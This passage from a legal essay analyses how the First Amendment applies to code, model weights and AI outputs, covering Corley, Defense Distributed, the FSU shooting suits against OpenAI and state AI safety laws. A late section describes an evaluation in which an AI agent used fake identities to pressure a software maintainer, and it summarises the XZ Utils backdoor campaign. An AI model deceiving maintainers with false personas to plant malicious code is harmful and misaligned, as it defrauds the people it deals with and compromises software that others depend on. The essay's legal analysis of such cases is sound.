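*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a defender. Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that programmers can speak to each other through code, but it upheld the federal ban on distributing such programs. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the program did to a DVD. The court also said that instructions from a programmer to a computer are never protected speech.

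### Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let people print guns at home. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal article, describes how the company's legal troubles continued after a settlement. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files, and the state made it a crime to send unlicensed residents digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a firearm.

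Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel in February 2026, held that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use that a law burdens expresses or communicates ideas, so purely functional code is not covered. Under her opinion, judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Krause repeated the law professor Orin Kerr's analogy that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She added that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

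The company lost because its complaint listed file types without explaining what they did or what ideas they conveyed, and it turned down a chance to amend. The court therefore never decided whether New Jersey's ban is constitutional. It did reject the argument that the ban was too vague, reasoning that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, even if it is sometimes hard to answer. California had no comparable test when it tried to define a dark pattern.

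Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code if judges find it expressive enough. Defense Distributed, which lost the case, says in its petition to the Supreme Court (2026) that the ruling created a split between appeals courts, and asks whether communicative code is covered "without more". The company has a point that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*, which treated all source code as protected.

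New Jersey first waived its right to respond in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), according to the Supreme Court's docket. But the Court requested a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and as of early December the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

A second dispute may supply the facts this one lacked. California has sued two other publishers of gun files, and one of them, with a gun manufacturer and several individuals, has sued the state in Florida. According to AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), an article in the gun-trade press, the plaintiffs describe the files as digital sculptures full of jokes and political satire, including a design that mocks the governor of Pennsylvania. They also say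 users must run other software and make their own choices before a printer can produce anything. A court could accept that the satire is speech and still let California regulate the files' function, the same approach the Second Circuit took to Corley's program.

The same reasoning matters for AI model weights, which nobody can read as a message. A developer who posts weights so that others can run the model is mostly distributing a tool, while a researcher who posts them so that others can study a training method has a better claim to be communicating. Under Krause's test, a law that barred developers from releasing the weights of a demonstrably dangerous model might face intermediate scrutiny or none, though no appeals court has ruled on this.

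### Dangerous answers from a model

Some model output is addressed to machines rather than people. When an AI agent breaks into a server, for example, it sends the server commands. Under *Corley* those commands are not speech, and the government can treat them as part of the intrusion. Much of cyber defence at the output layer therefore raises no First Amendment problem.

The difficulty starts when a person asks a model for help and the model answers in words. Salib argues that safety laws have to regulate those answers directly, because nobody can certify a model as safe by inspecting its weights, and careful selection of training data does not guarantee safety either. A regulator would have to test the model's answers and attach consequences to the results, from liability for each bad answer to a ban on release.

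If a model's answers are protected speech, a law against dangerous ones is content-based, because an official has to read the text to tell instructions for a nerve agent from harmless ones. Salib thinks a law that covered only the very worst outputs might survive strict scrutiny, but he doubts that a broader one would. Users can often trick a model into answering questions it has learned to refuse, so he wants a buffer zone in which developers also face legal consequences if their models readily explain how to make tear gas. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to let the government enforce an internet-pornography law because filtering software might have worked as well with less restriction, and Salib reads the case as a warning against such buffer zones. *Brandenburg* would be even harder to satisfy, since a regulator who tests a model before release acts long before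 any harm is imminent.

Salib's preferred standards avoid most of this, since preventing mass murder would easily satisfy *Mandel*. For the case where output is a tool for people's own speech, he relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let a city keep adult cinemas away from homes and schools. The rule depended on what a cinema showed, but its aim was to prevent crime nearby. By the same reasoning, Salib says, a rule against weapons instructions aims to prevent deaths, not to restrict ideas.

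The comparison with *Renton* is shaky. The crime in that case came from the cinemas' presence in a neighbourhood, whereas a weapon recipe does harm because a reader understands and follows it. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court held that how listeners react to speech is not a content-neutral reason for regulating it. A cautious legislature would assume that strict scrutiny applies and draft the law to meet it.

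Some of Salib's points would help such a law even then, although he uses them to argue for the easier tests. A rule on weapons instructions can define the forbidden output without mentioning politics, and experts can check whether an answer would give real assistance. The output is also closely tied to the harm. The rule would restrict little public debate, because people can still argue about chemical weapons, their history and whether to ban them without a working recipe. A law against persuasive messages on the shutdown bill would have none of these advantages.

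There are two good objections to a broad ban on dangerous answers. First, strong controls on materials are a less restrictive alternative, so a ban on information is harder to justify under strict scrutiny. A government would have to show that someone could get round those controls. Second, mainly in computer security, defenders need to know how attacks work. Researchers publish flaws partly to make companies fix them, and a rule that made models refuse every question about a vulnerability would hurt the people who repair systems.

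### The Florida State University lawsuits

The first large test of liability for dangerous answers concerns ordinary facts. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 the family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee. The family alleges wrongful death, gross negligence, a defective product and failure to warn, and says that Ikner had sent ChatGPT thousands of messages (Gold 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*).

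The complaint alleges that ChatGPT supplied facts that helped Ikner plan, such as when the campus was busiest, and that it "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions. It also alleges, as quoted in WUSF's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026), that ChatGPT failed to connect conversations that together "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people. OpenAI replied publicly that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal.

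OpenAI's defence in court has been broader. By late September it was arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Curley's (2026) Law360 report, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing, in Field's (2026) summary, that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. On 25 November Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that it had asked the court to dismiss several amended suits, arguing that established law does not recognise the claims.

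In a suit over a shooting, a widow told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). This suggests that the company had raised it.

Each accusation raises a different speech question. The one about facts looks weakest, because *Rice* depended on the publisher's admitted intention to help criminals, and no sensible rule could forbid telling people when a building is busy.

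The claim about encouragement is closer to persuasion. Lyons argues that a suit like this is content-based, whatever the plaintiffs call it, because the harm comes entirely from what the chatbot said. He relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected people who had picketed a soldier's funeral with anti-gay signs from a suit for emotional distress. But Krause noted that the First Amendment gives manufacturers no absolute protection when defective code in their products causes damage. That helps the families only if the court agrees that ChatGPT is a product.

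The claim that OpenAI should have recognised the danger raises the fewest speech problems, because it concerns what the company did with its own information. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Florida's courts have been reluctant to adopt this duty, and a company with hundreds of millions of users differs considerably from a therapist.

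In another group of cases, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known. Gold reports that OpenAI staff had flagged the account of the person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not alerted the authorities, and that Sam Altman later apologised. OpenAI now says that human reviewers check flagged accounts and decide whether to notify the authorities. A law requiring this would not restrict what ChatGPT says, but strangers would read more private conversations.

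### Challenges to AI safety laws

American states have so far avoided most of these problems by regulating what developers disclose. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most powerful models, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that all three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and no developer appears to have challenged any of the three laws under the First Amendment.

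California's AB 2013 requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels it to speak. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the trial court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law. SpaceXAI appealed and wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the most lenient test, which requires only that a law have a rational basis. If the appeals court chose strict scrutiny, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk.

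The frontier laws might be more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a compelled-speech challenge in one respect. AB 2013 requires a summary of training data, which is a statement of fact, whereas a safety framework sets out a company's own view of which dangers matter. The Ninth Circuit was suspicious of that kind of compelled opinion when it ruled for X on content-moderation reports. A duty to report an incident privately to a regulator should be much safer from challenge.

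xAI's other suit deals with output more directly. It challenged Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in April 2026, before the law was due to take effect. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes its claim that the law would force it to change the training and answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's positions on contested subjects. The company cites *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create sites for same-sex weddings. Those cases are much less help to a company that objects to a rule against nerve-agent instructions, since few developers would claim that such instructions express their views.

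### A persuasion campaign that ends in code

Real attacks can combine persuasion with hacking, as in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs, where an AI agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer. People had already used this method against XZ Utils, a compression tool built into many versions of Linux. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan spent about two years making useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the volunteer in charge was too slow and should share control. The volunteer gave Jia Tan that control. In early 2024 a hidden back door appeared in the software, and a Microsoft engineer found it after noticing that logins were taking slightly too long.

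Suppose the AI in the running case did the same. Its complaints about slow updates would be opinions, which the First Amendment protects if AI output counts as protected speech. The false names would probably be protected too, under *Alvarez*. Federal fraud law might not apply, because in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) the Supreme Court limited the wire-fraud statute to schemes to obtain traditional property, and permission to edit a free program may not qualify. Up to this point, the government would have little legal basis to act.

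The legal position changes when the AI submits the harmful code, because that code acts on machines and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers it. If the AI acted alone, there would be no person to prosecute, but defenders could stop the attack at this stage. The project could require a second maintainer to review every change, or accept code only from contributors whose identity it had checked. A private project needs no First Amendment justification for either rule, and a government could insist on the same review for software it buys. These controls would work even if the maintainer never realised that his new friends were fake.

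### The routes compared

Methods of persuasion can also be published. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested ways of making chatbots more persuasive, and anyone can read the results. A ban on publishing such research would be hard to distinguish from a ban on books about salesmanship or public speaking.

The table gives the likely legal position in the United States. "None" means no First Amendment scrutiny. The entries on output are predictions that assume a court treats output as protected speech. Salib would apply easier tests in those cases.

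| Layer | Cyberattacks | Weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Ban on intrusion, or deletion of malicious code: none | Ban on possessing a pathogen, or screening of DNA orders: none | Ban on a recruit's theft: none. Ban on a recruit's letter to a legislator: strict scrutiny, and it would fail |
| Technical information | Ban on distributing attack programs: intermediate scrutiny under *Corley*, perhaps none in the Third Circuit if the code is purely functional | Ban on teaching with criminal intent: probably valid. Ban on publication whatever the intent: strict scrutiny | Ban on publishing persuasion methods: strict scrutiny, and it would almost certainly fail |
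| Model's output | Limits on commands to machines: probably none. Limits on advice to users: strict scrutiny, which a narrow rule might pass | Ban on instructions for the deadliest weapons: strict scrutiny, which it might pass. Ban with a wide buffer zone: strict scrutiny, with doubtful prospects | Ban on lies that obtain money: valid as a rule against fraud. Ban on honest political argument: strict scrutiny, and it would fail |
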